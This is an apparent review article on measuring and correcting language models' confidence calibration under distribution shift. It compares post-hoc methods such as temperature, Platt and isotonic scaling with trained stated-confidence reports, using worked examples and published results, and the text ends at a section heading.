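# Trained self-reports of uncertainty versus post-hoc calibration under distribution shift

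## What confidence, calibration and distribution shift mean

In machine learning, confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the answers are correct. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so users need a confidence number to decide which answers to check. The two main ways to get one are to train the model to write it along with its answer, or to leave the model unchanged and fit a correction to its scores using questions with known answers. Both methods learn from one set of data, the source, and are then used on another, the target. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and a method that was reliable on the source may fail on the target.

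Suppose developers train a model to state its confidence on mathematics problems, then test it on other mathematics problems. Nine in ten of the answers it marks "90% sure" are right. A pharmacist then asks the model whether two drugs are safe together, and it replies that it is 90% sure they are. The pharmacist can't tell from the mathematics results whether it is wiser to act on this answer or spend twenty minutes looking it up.

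*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, then tests them on graduate-level science questions and trivia. Their calibration there was better than that of rival methods, though still some way from perfect. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, considers a clinical deployment in which the system must fix a confidence threshold before it sees any new kind of case. The model acts on cases above the threshold and defers the rest. If answers given with 0.9 confidence are right less than nine times in ten on the new cases, the model acts on more wrong answers than planned.

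### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the definition that later work on language models took over. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. That proportion depends on which questions the model is asked, so calibration is a property of a model together with a distribution of questions. Guo and colleagues assumed that the data for training, for fitting the correction and for testing all came from one distribution. A model that is calibrated on that distribution may not be calibrated on another, so its calibration has to be tested again there.

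Confidence is continuous, so no finite sample can test the equation at every p. The usual stand-in is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) put an equal number of predictions in each bin, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

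The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence pᵢ and outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gets the lowest (best) expected score. If an answer has probability q of being right, reporting p gives an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q.

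AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, with confidence p₊ and p₋:

AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½ · P(p₊ = p₋)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

Now suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and that three methods attach confidence to those same ten answers.

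| Method | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 on all | 0.6 on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 0.8 on four, 0.4 on two | 0.8 on one, 0.4 on three | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 0.95 on all | 0.85 on all | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The flat method puts every answer in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The graded method also has an ECE of zero, because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right and two of the five at 0.4 are right. It gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 of the 24 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The inflated method gives every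 right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but it gives its four wrong answers a confidence of 0.85, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

The flat method is therefore perfectly calibrated but useless to the pharmacist, who would read "60%" beside every answer. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) raises the objection that a method can get a perfect ECE by returning the base rate for every case. It also breaks the Brier score, where lower is better, into three terms. The score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes (0.24 for six right out of ten), minus a term for how well the method separates likely from unlikely answers, which ECE leaves out, plus a term for miscalibration. Separation lowers the graded method's score by 0.04. It lowers the inflated method's score by the full 0.24, but miscalibration adds 0.29. The inflated method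 is still easier to fix than the flat one, because changing 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0 would make it perfect. Rescaling can't help the flat method separate answers because its ten numbers are identical.

Real systems can also have one of these qualities without the other. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models and found that good calibration did not reliably come with good ranking of errors. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods on about 347,000 reasoning traces from six models. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different methods, and neither figure is good.

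### Where a confidence number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The confidence signal that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer's own tokens, usually averaged so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing can have a low probability even when the claim is certain. The signal can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. Once the reasoning has arrived at 42, the token "42" is nearly certain, even if the reasoning was unsound. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested fifteen pairings of a model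 with a set of mathematics problems, and in all of them averaging over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens.

A different route is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the word "True":

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

Kadavath and colleagues introduced this signal in 2022. In their models, it was near 50% when the prompt included no worked examples and reasonably calibrated when the prompt included several.

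Agreement among samples can measure confidence without access to the model's probabilities. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures how alike the answers are. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method needs several runs for each question and gives high confidence when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

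Stated confidence is the number the model writes in its text, as in "Confidence: 80". It adds one line of output and can be obtained through any chat window.

Two other signals need a second, trained component. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an output) to predict whether the answer is correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy is readable along one direction in activation space, while stated confidence lies along another, almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity below 0.04). A probe can therefore give a good estimate for an answer even when the model's stated confidence in that answer is poor. An outside predictor is a separate model that learns to predict whether the target model's answers are correct. It can work from text alone,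 as the text encoders in the comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues did, so an overseer can use it without access to the target's weights.

### Asking for a number and training for one

When prompted for their confidence, most models give a high figure. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65.1%, and its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.548). Larger models do better but are still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The stated figures were also coarse, and more than nine in ten of those from models without a reasoning mode were multiples of five.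 *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right itself. This explanation is plausible for models that are only prompted to state their confidence. It is weaker for a trained self-report, which is confidence stated by a model whose training tied the number to its own record of right and wrong answers. That training gives the model evidence about its own errors, which prompting alone does not, so results for prompted models are little guide to what training can do.

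Researchers often call these reports introspective. The word means only that the number comes from the model itself, whether or not the model has real self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict which questions they could answer, conceded that such a model might be learning how hard a question is in general. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. In either case, the model could score well on familiar questions but report confidence that doesn't match its abilities on others.

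### Kinds of shift

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) defines distribution shift, in the most general sense, as any difference between the training and test distributions. Michel adds that this definition is too broad to be useful, because it includes cases no method could handle, such as a test in which every label is reversed. The standard categories are narrower. In covariate shift, the inputs x change but the rule from x to the label y stays fixed. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. In concept shift, the rule from x to y changes.

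Experiments on confidence use more concrete kinds of shift. Corrupted input is the clearest form of covariate shift. Ovadia and colleagues blurred and distorted images in sixteen ways, at five strengths each, without changing the correct labels. The pharmacist's case is a change of subject. Language and style can also change within a subject, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) varies these within medicine. A new answer format can do harm even when the subject stays the same. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped markedly, and even their largest model was biased against choosing the new option.

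Harder questions alone can ruin calibration. For a confidence method, the label is whether the answer was correct, so harder questions change the label frequencies by making positive labels rarer. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Suppose a model is right on 80% of mathematics problems, and its answers marked 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 among answers marked 0.9, so that mark multiplies the odds by 2.25. Now suppose the model is right on only 50% of medical questions, but the distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers are the same as before. The overall odds are now 1 to 1, so the odds among answers marked 0.9 are 2.25 to 1, and only 69% of them are correct. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the two confidence distributions. The model still ranks its answers as well as before, but its confidence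 scores are too high.

Ma and colleagues measured something close to this. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.824 on GSM8K to 0.350 on GSMHard, which has the same subject and format but is harder. The ECE of its answer-token confidence rose from 0.166 to 0.622. This rise was nearly unavoidable because confidence stayed close to 1, and ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Averaging confidence over the whole solution gave a very low ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K but 0.457 on GSMHard.

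Models' stated confidence changes with difficulty, but too little. Michael and colleagues isolated this effect by asking models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. Moving to easier questions therefore also harms calibration, because it makes a model underconfident. Experiments that change subject usually change difficulty at the same time. Lin and colleagues trained a model on sums where its median accuracy was 21% and tested it on questions with different content, where the median was 65%. A poor score on the new questions could come from the change in content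 or the change in difficulty.

### Four views

Researchers take four positions on which signal to trust after a distribution shift. Advocates of post-hoc calibration hold that a model's own scores contain enough information to be usable as probabilities after a correction with one or two fitted constants, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling. Advocates of trained self-report hold that a model can learn to judge its own answers, even on subjects absent from its training. Others reply that an outside predictor does as well from the same text, which would mean that the model has little privileged knowledge (information about its own correctness that an outside observer cannot obtain). Advocates of probes hold that the model's activations contain a better signal than its written output.

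## The case for post-hoc scaling, and its record when inputs change

Post-hoc calibration assumes that a model's scores already separate answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't, but don't match the actual probabilities. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the developer uses scores and outcomes on questions with known answers to fit a function that turns 0.9 into 0.7.

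### Why developers scale

A correction with one or two constants needs little data and has little room to overfit. Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling for modern neural networks in 2017, compared it with a much larger correction on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. The larger correction, which fits a full matrix of weights with about 10,000 constants, overfitted the same data and raised the ECE to 0.255.

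Temperature scaling still works on newer networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. They fitted each correction on a tenth of the validation images and tested it on the rest. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent network, from 0.094 to 0.016, and the older Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021.

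Temperature scaling also keeps the model's answers the same, which training does not guarantee. Dividing every option's score by the same positive number cannot change which option scores highest. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a training method called CALM as a replacement for scaling. In one test, CALM lowered the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B from 59.8% to 51.6%. CALM took about two hours of training on one graphics processor, while temperature scaling took less than a minute. When the fitting and test questions came from the same benchmark, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four language models in the study.

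An auditor can also check the correction without running the model, by recomputing the temperature from the logged scores and the right answers. If the developer releases a new version, or a hospital wants the model calibrated on its own cases, fitting a new temperature takes little time once the labels are collected. A developer who retrains the model instead has to check its other abilities again.

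Even without a shift, a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot separate right from wrong answers any better than before.

### How to fit the correction

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a raw number for each option, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides each logit by a constant T before that step:

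pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A T above 1 flattens them, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 sharpens them, which corrects underconfidence. The developer fits T by minimizing the average of −log p(right option) over the labelled questions. Like the Brier score, this quantity is a proper scoring rule. Jin and colleagues searched for the minimum numerically between T = 0.1 and T = 10.

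Open-ended answers have no list of options. The developer can then use a two-way score s, such as P(True), and work with its log odds, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)). The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns log odds back into a probability, so temperature scaling becomes

corrected confidence = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling adds a second constant. It takes any score u, which may be log odds or an average token probability, and passes it through a logistic curve:

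q = σ(a·u + b)

The developer chooses the slope a and intercept b that minimize the average of −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)], where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0 when u is the log odds of a two-way score. The slope spreads the confidences out or draws them together, and the intercept moves them all up or down.

Isotonic regression drops the logistic curve and assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower confidence. Among all functions g with that property, it picks the one that minimizes Σᵢ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)². It does this by sorting the answers by score and merging neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose four answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so they both get their average, and the fitted confidences are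 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With more data, the fit is a staircase that can follow any rising curve, but each step depends on only a few answers, so the method needs more labels than Platt scaling.

Spline calibration also sorts the answers by score, but fits a smooth curve instead of a staircase. Let H(t) be the number of correct answers in the lowest-scoring fraction t of the data, divided by the total number of answers. Where 70% of answers are right, H rises with a slope of 0.7, so the slope of H at any point is the probability of a correct answer at that score. Because the raw H is jagged, the method approximates it with cubic polynomials that join smoothly at fixed points, called knots, and uses the slope of the approximation as the corrected confidence.

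Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic and spline calibration, which fit flexible curves, beat temperature scaling for every network on ordinary ImageNet images. But temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four medical image datasets, which ranged from about 800 to about 110,000 images.

### When a fitted correction stays right

Let S be the score of an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With enough source data, a flexible correction g approaches

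g(s) = P_source(Y = 1 | S = s)

On the target data, an answer with score s gets confidence g(s), but it is correct with probability P_target(Y = 1 | S = s). The correction therefore stays right if

P_target(Y = 1 | S = s) = P_source(Y = 1 | S = s)

for every score that occurs in the target data. (If g gives several scores the same confidence, it is enough for the accuracy of that group to match.) The number of answers at each score may change freely. If the target data contain many more answers at 0.5 and fewer at 0.9, the correction still holds as long as each score means what it did before. When the condition fails, the calibration error on the target is the average gap between the two sides, weighted by how often each score occurs there.

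This condition is harder to meet than it looks. A score groups together many different questions, and its accuracy is an average over them:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σₓ P(x | S = s) · P(Y = 1 | x)

Suppose the pharmacist's model gives a score of 0.9 to routine questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and to some obscure ones, which it gets right 45% of the time. In the source data, 90% of the questions with this score are routine, so the model gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90 of them right. In the pharmacy, half are obscure, so it gets only 70% right. The score is still 0.9, and the model is no worse at any single question. Pure covariate shift, here a change only in the mix of questions, is therefore enough to make the correction fail.

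Post-hoc scaling applies the same fitted constants to every question, so an unfamiliar input can lower the corrected confidence only if it lowers the model's own score. The method therefore handles unfamiliar inputs only as well as the model's own scores do.

Suppose that, in the source data, 70% of the answers with a raw two-way score of 0.9 are right. The log odds of 0.9 are log 9, or 2.20, and those of 0.7 are log(7/3), or 0.85, so a temperature of T = 2.20 / 0.85, about 2.6, turns 0.9 into 0.7. If the model then moves to new questions where only 40% of the answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right, the old temperature still gives 0.7, which is 30 percentage points too high.

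Fitting a new temperature would not solve the problem. As T grows, the corrected confidence falls towards 0.5 but never below it, because the log odds of 0.4 are negative and dividing 2.20 by a positive number cannot give a negative one. A refitted Platt curve can reach 0.4 if the slope stays at 1/2.6 and the intercept moves from 0 to about −1.25. For a question with four options, the lower limit for the top option is 0.25, so temperature scaling can lower the confidence further.

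The intercept is also the natural constant to change when questions get harder. When only the overall accuracy A changes, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, the log odds of every answer move by the same constant:

logit P_target(correct | s) = logit P_source(correct | s) + logit(A_target) − logit(A_source)

A refit of the intercept can absorb such a shift completely. A fitted temperature has no term for it.

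### The record on images

Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2019. They fitted a temperature on clean images and kept it fixed as they increasingly distorted the test images. Temperature scaling did well on clean and lightly distorted images, but under heavy distortion it fell far behind ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. The best-calibrated methods on ordinary test images were often not the best on distorted ones, so developers could not rely on an ordinary test to choose a method.

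The networks of that period were overconfident, and distortion made them more so. A temperature above 1 lowered their confidence, but not enough. Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern in newer networks when they tested ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA against three older designs on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 natural photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

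The three newer networks were underconfident on clean images. As the corruption got worse, their accuracy fell more than their confidence, so the gap between the two narrowed and their uncorrected ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, uncorrected ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images for the newer networks, and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

Post-hoc calibration removed this accidental protection. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. The three other corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at both levels, and all of them failed on the moderate shift of ImageNet-V2. Correction improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. It helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on both datasets, though less on ImageNet-A, and made little difference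 to the Swin Transformer.

The direction of the original error explains most of this. Suppose a network gets 86% of clean images right with an average confidence of 0.78. The fitted temperature is below 1, which raises the average to about 0.86. On corrupted images, accuracy drops to 65% and average raw confidence drops to 0.65. The raw confidence now matches accuracy, but the same temperature raises it to about 0.71. The sharpening that was correct on clean images adds to the overconfidence that the shift produces. A network that is overconfident on clean images gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence and still helps after the shift, even if the correction is too small.

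Although correction made the newer networks' calibration worse under severe shifts, their ECE was still lower than that of the older networks. The results also give some support to simpler corrections, since the advantage of isotonic and spline calibration over temperature scaling shrank as the shift grew, and reversed for the Vision Transformer at the highest severity. A flexible curve fits more of the detail of the source data, and that detail may be absent from the target data.

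All of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of categories. It shows how a fitted constant can fail, but a language model's confidence may be off in the other direction or change differently on unfamiliar questions.

### The record on language models

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of a transferred temperature. They tested four open language models of seven or eight billion parameters after preference alignment, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer and tends to make it overconfident. The test questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks in general knowledge, medicine and school science. They used two temperatures, one derived from the same kind of questions and the other from a setting built on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

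| Model | ECE without correction | T from Alpaca setting | ECE with that T | T from matching questions | ECE with that T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.53 | 0.251 | 2.18 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 1.42 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 1.48 | 0.061 | 1.98 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 2.00 | 0.274 | 6.44 | 0.056 |

The ideal temperature on the test questions was above 1 for every model. For Llama and Vicuna, the Alpaca setting gave a temperature below 1, so the correction sharpened probabilities that were already too sharp, and the ECE rose. For OLMo and Mistral, the transferred temperature was above 1 but lower than ideal, and the ECE fell. Much as with the image classifiers, whether the transfer helped or hurt depended on which side of 1 the temperature was on.

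The source data may have been an unusually bad choice. Jin and colleagues do not specify exactly which examples they used to fit the transferred temperature, but their appendix describes a multiple-choice version of Alpaca in which the right answer is always option A and the wrong options are trivial. A model that gets nearly all such questions right would look underconfident, so fitting on them would give a low temperature. If the temperature was fitted on these questions, the experiment measured a shift from trivial to hard questions, which a careful developer would avoid. The result would still be a fair warning about using whatever labelled data are at hand.

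CALM had a lower ECE than the transferred temperature on three of the four models, all but OLMo. Its results varied between training runs, and on Mistral its ECE averaged 0.149 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.121. Jin and colleagues argue that a single constant is too simple, because language models can be more overconfident about some answer options than others. When they reduced CALM's many constants to scalars on Mistral, its ECE rose from 0.082 to 0.314. But a single temperature fitted on matching questions gave the same model an ECE of 0.056, so one constant was enough for the target, and the difficulty was finding its value from other data.

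Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a more flexible correction, called BASC, on nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The score was the average token probability of the whole response. The researchers sampled two responses to each question, recorded whether the final answers agreed, and fitted an isotonic curve from the score to that agreement. The fit uses agreement in place of correctness, so it needs no labeled answers.

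When the fitting and test questions came from the same set, the correction cut the average ECE from 0.102 to 0.045 on mathematics and from 0.293 to 0.094 on factual question answering. The results after a shift were mixed. Transferring the fitted curve between groups of languages within one mathematics benchmark lowered the ECE from 0.135 to 0.081. Transferring it between question-answering sets lowered the ECE from 0.290 to 0.180, a much smaller gain than on matched data. Transferring it between the mathematics sets GSM8K and PolyMath raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140 and the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.153.

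Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs across data sets, which would violate the invariance condition. The good result across languages is consistent with this, because the subject and benchmark stayed the same. However, the experiment is an imperfect test of ordinary scaling. The curve was fitted to agreement, so part of its error on new data may come from a change in how well agreement tracks correctness. The researchers compared isotonic regression with Platt and temperature scaling only without a shift, where isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE when the score was the token probability.

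A model's uncorrected confidence can change very little on new material, even when its accuracy falls. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained Llama3-8B further on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. They did not test temperature scaling, but they reported the calibration of the model's uncorrected probabilities for the answer options. Accuracy fell from 92.8% on ARC-Easy to 72.1% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, and the ECE rose from 0.065 to 0.254.

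If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus ECE, which is about 99% on ARC-Easy and about 97% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was more than twenty points lower on CommonsenseQA, but confidence was only about two points lower. A temperature fitted on ARC-Easy would lower average confidence on both sets, but the scores it adjusts would contain almost no information that CommonsenseQA was harder.

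The same experiments suggest that further training causes part of this. Xie and colleagues found that calibration was best early in fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a trained model to a task. On the science question set SciQ, later steps raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but also raised its ECE from 0.028 to 0.063. When they kept the model close to its early predictions, its ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.254 to 0.125 because the scores themselves were better, an improvement that no correction after training can provide.

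### Near-certain scores

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, make a more general objection to scaling token probabilities. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, which have also been trained to follow requests. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception.

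Reasoning models from different providers distributed probability differently. The gpt-oss and Magistral models committed to one option early in their reasoning and gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 went through several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out. The comparison was observational, so it cannot show which part of training caused the difference.

Müller and colleagues argue that temperature and Platt scaling cannot repair the collapsed scores, because both methods assume that a higher score still means a more reliable answer. They did not test this with a scaling experiment. The argument is right if the scores have become equal, as in the flat method in the ten-question example, or if their order is random.

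However, scores close to 1 can still be useful. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but their log odds are 4.6 and 9.2. A temperature of 5 turns them into 0.72 and 0.86. If answers scored 0.9999 are more reliable than those scored 0.99, the original scores already contained that information, and scaling makes the difference easier to see. The Mistral model that Jin and colleagues tested needed a temperature of 6.44 on matching questions, which reduced its ECE from 0.335 to 0.056.

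A developer can find out which case applies by computing AUROC on the raw log odds before fitting anything. If it is near 0.5, no scaling method will help. Even if AUROC is good on the source data, the scores may rank answers poorly on the target data. Token probabilities rank answers only weakly even without a shift. Over the 36 model-dataset pairs that Zollo and colleagues tested without one, their AUROC averaged 0.655 before correction and 0.647 after.

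### Repairs and what they assume

Defenders of post-hoc calibration accept that a scaling constant fitted on one source distribution will not suit every target distribution. To address this, they either use more information about the target or design the correction to handle a range of possible targets.

A developer can fit the correction on several kinds of data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fits a temperature for each of several source domains, then learns to predict the temperature for a new one. The method assumes that the developer has labelled data from several domains and that the target resembles them, which Roschewitz and colleagues call highly impractical. With only one source, a developer can randomly distort its images and fit the correction on those, but the distortions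 have to resemble the real shift. A language-model developer could fit on several subjects and difficulty levels. This would at least avoid the Alpaca problem, but questions about drug interactions might still behave unlike any subject in the set.

Matching the correction to the target's difficulty takes less data. The developer can keep one calibrator for easy questions and another for hard ones, and choose or blend them according to the model's likely accuracy. The log-odds formula gives a simple version in which only the intercept changes. Ma and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 0.824 on GSM8K to 0.350 on GSMHard, which is a change of −2.16 in log odds. Applying that change would lower a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 on GSM8K to 0.51 on GSMHard.

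This adjustment assumes that the score distributions for right answers and for wrong answers stay the same on the target, and that someone can estimate accuracy there. If scores already fall somewhat on harder questions, applying the full adjustment will overshoot. The adjustment also depends only on the target's accuracy, so it cannot correct a change in which questions get high scores.

Other methods give each input its own temperature. Density-aware calibration measures how far an input's activations are from those of the source examples, and adjusts the temperature by that distance. It therefore uses information that the final score lacks. It assumes that overconfidence increases with distance, so only inputs far from the source data need softer scores.

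Energy-based calibration works from the logits alone. For each input it computes the energy F(z) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is low when the logits are large. It fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of source inputs that the model got right. It fits another, P₂, to the energies of the model's mistakes together with some outliers, which are images unrelated to the task. The temperature for a new input is then

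T(z) = T₀ − θ₁P₁(F(z)) + θ₂P₂(F(z))

where T₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature and θ₁ and θ₂ are two further fitted constants. With positive constants, an input whose energy is typical of mistakes and outliers gets a higher temperature, and so a lower confidence. The method assumes that real unfamiliar inputs also have unusual energies. If an unfamiliar question produces ordinary logits, it gets an ordinary temperature.

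Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks to test these ideas under realistic shifts, such as chest X-rays from a different hospital, mammograms from other scanners, and sketches in place of photographs. Density-aware calibration helped a great deal on the mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks. Energy-based calibration did well, but its fit included outliers, which gave it an advantage over the standard methods.

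The researchers therefore gave the same outliers to the standard methods. They added pictures of textures to the fitting data, about one for every ten ordinary images, and set the target for each to equal probability across all categories. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as energy-based calibration and gave the most consistent results across tasks. Once the comparison controlled for outliers, the calibration methods no longer differed significantly. The texture pictures helped even on medical tasks, where the real images look nothing like them.

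This gain came from lower confidence on all inputs, not from temperature scaling learning to recognize unfamiliar images. A fitted temperature is one number applied to every input, so the outliers could only change its value. Because their labels were evenly spread over the categories, they raised it, which lowered confidence. Lower confidence improves calibration on shifted data when models are overconfident there, but it should worsen calibration on familiar data. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on the source distribution.

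Outliers thus act as a safety margin. The developer has to choose its size without knowing the shift, and too large a margin does harm. In tests that averaged the predictions of three models, adding outliers to the fit often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar images. A plausible reason is that averaging models that disagree already lowers confidence. For these ensembles, scaling each model without outliers and then averaging worked best under shift. As described above, raising the temperature also cannot bring a language model's two-way score from 0.9 to below 0.5, however low the accuracy is.

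Refitting on the target avoids most of these guesses. BASC can do this without labels because it needs only two sampled responses for each fitting question, but it assumes that agreement between responses tracks correctness on the target. This assumption held well for mathematics, where agreement over 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037, but less well for factual questions, where the ECE was 0.144. If a model keeps repeating a false answer, the correction will raise the model's confidence in that answer.

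A small labelled sample from the target is safer. In the worked example, suppose the developer checks 100 new answers with a score of 0.9 and finds 40 right. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to reject the old figure of 70% and to fit a new Platt intercept. The sample has to represent the new questions, and someone has to notice that the questions have changed before collecting it. A pharmacist who asks a single question about a rare drug has no such sample, and the fitted constant applies the same correction to every answer with the same score.

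## Supervised training of stated confidence

Training a model to state its own confidence removes this restriction. The developer collects the model's answers, labels each with the probability that it is correct, and trains the model further to state such probabilities itself. The model can then draw on everything it computes about the question, so it can give different confidence to two answers with the same token probability. If this skill is as general as its proponents believe, a model trained on mathematics could give the pharmacist a usable probability for an answer about drugs.

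A developer can check whether an answer is right but cannot observe its probability of being right, so every method needs a substitute for that probability as its training label. Much of the difference between good and bad results comes from the choice of substitute.

### GPT-3 and CalibratedMath

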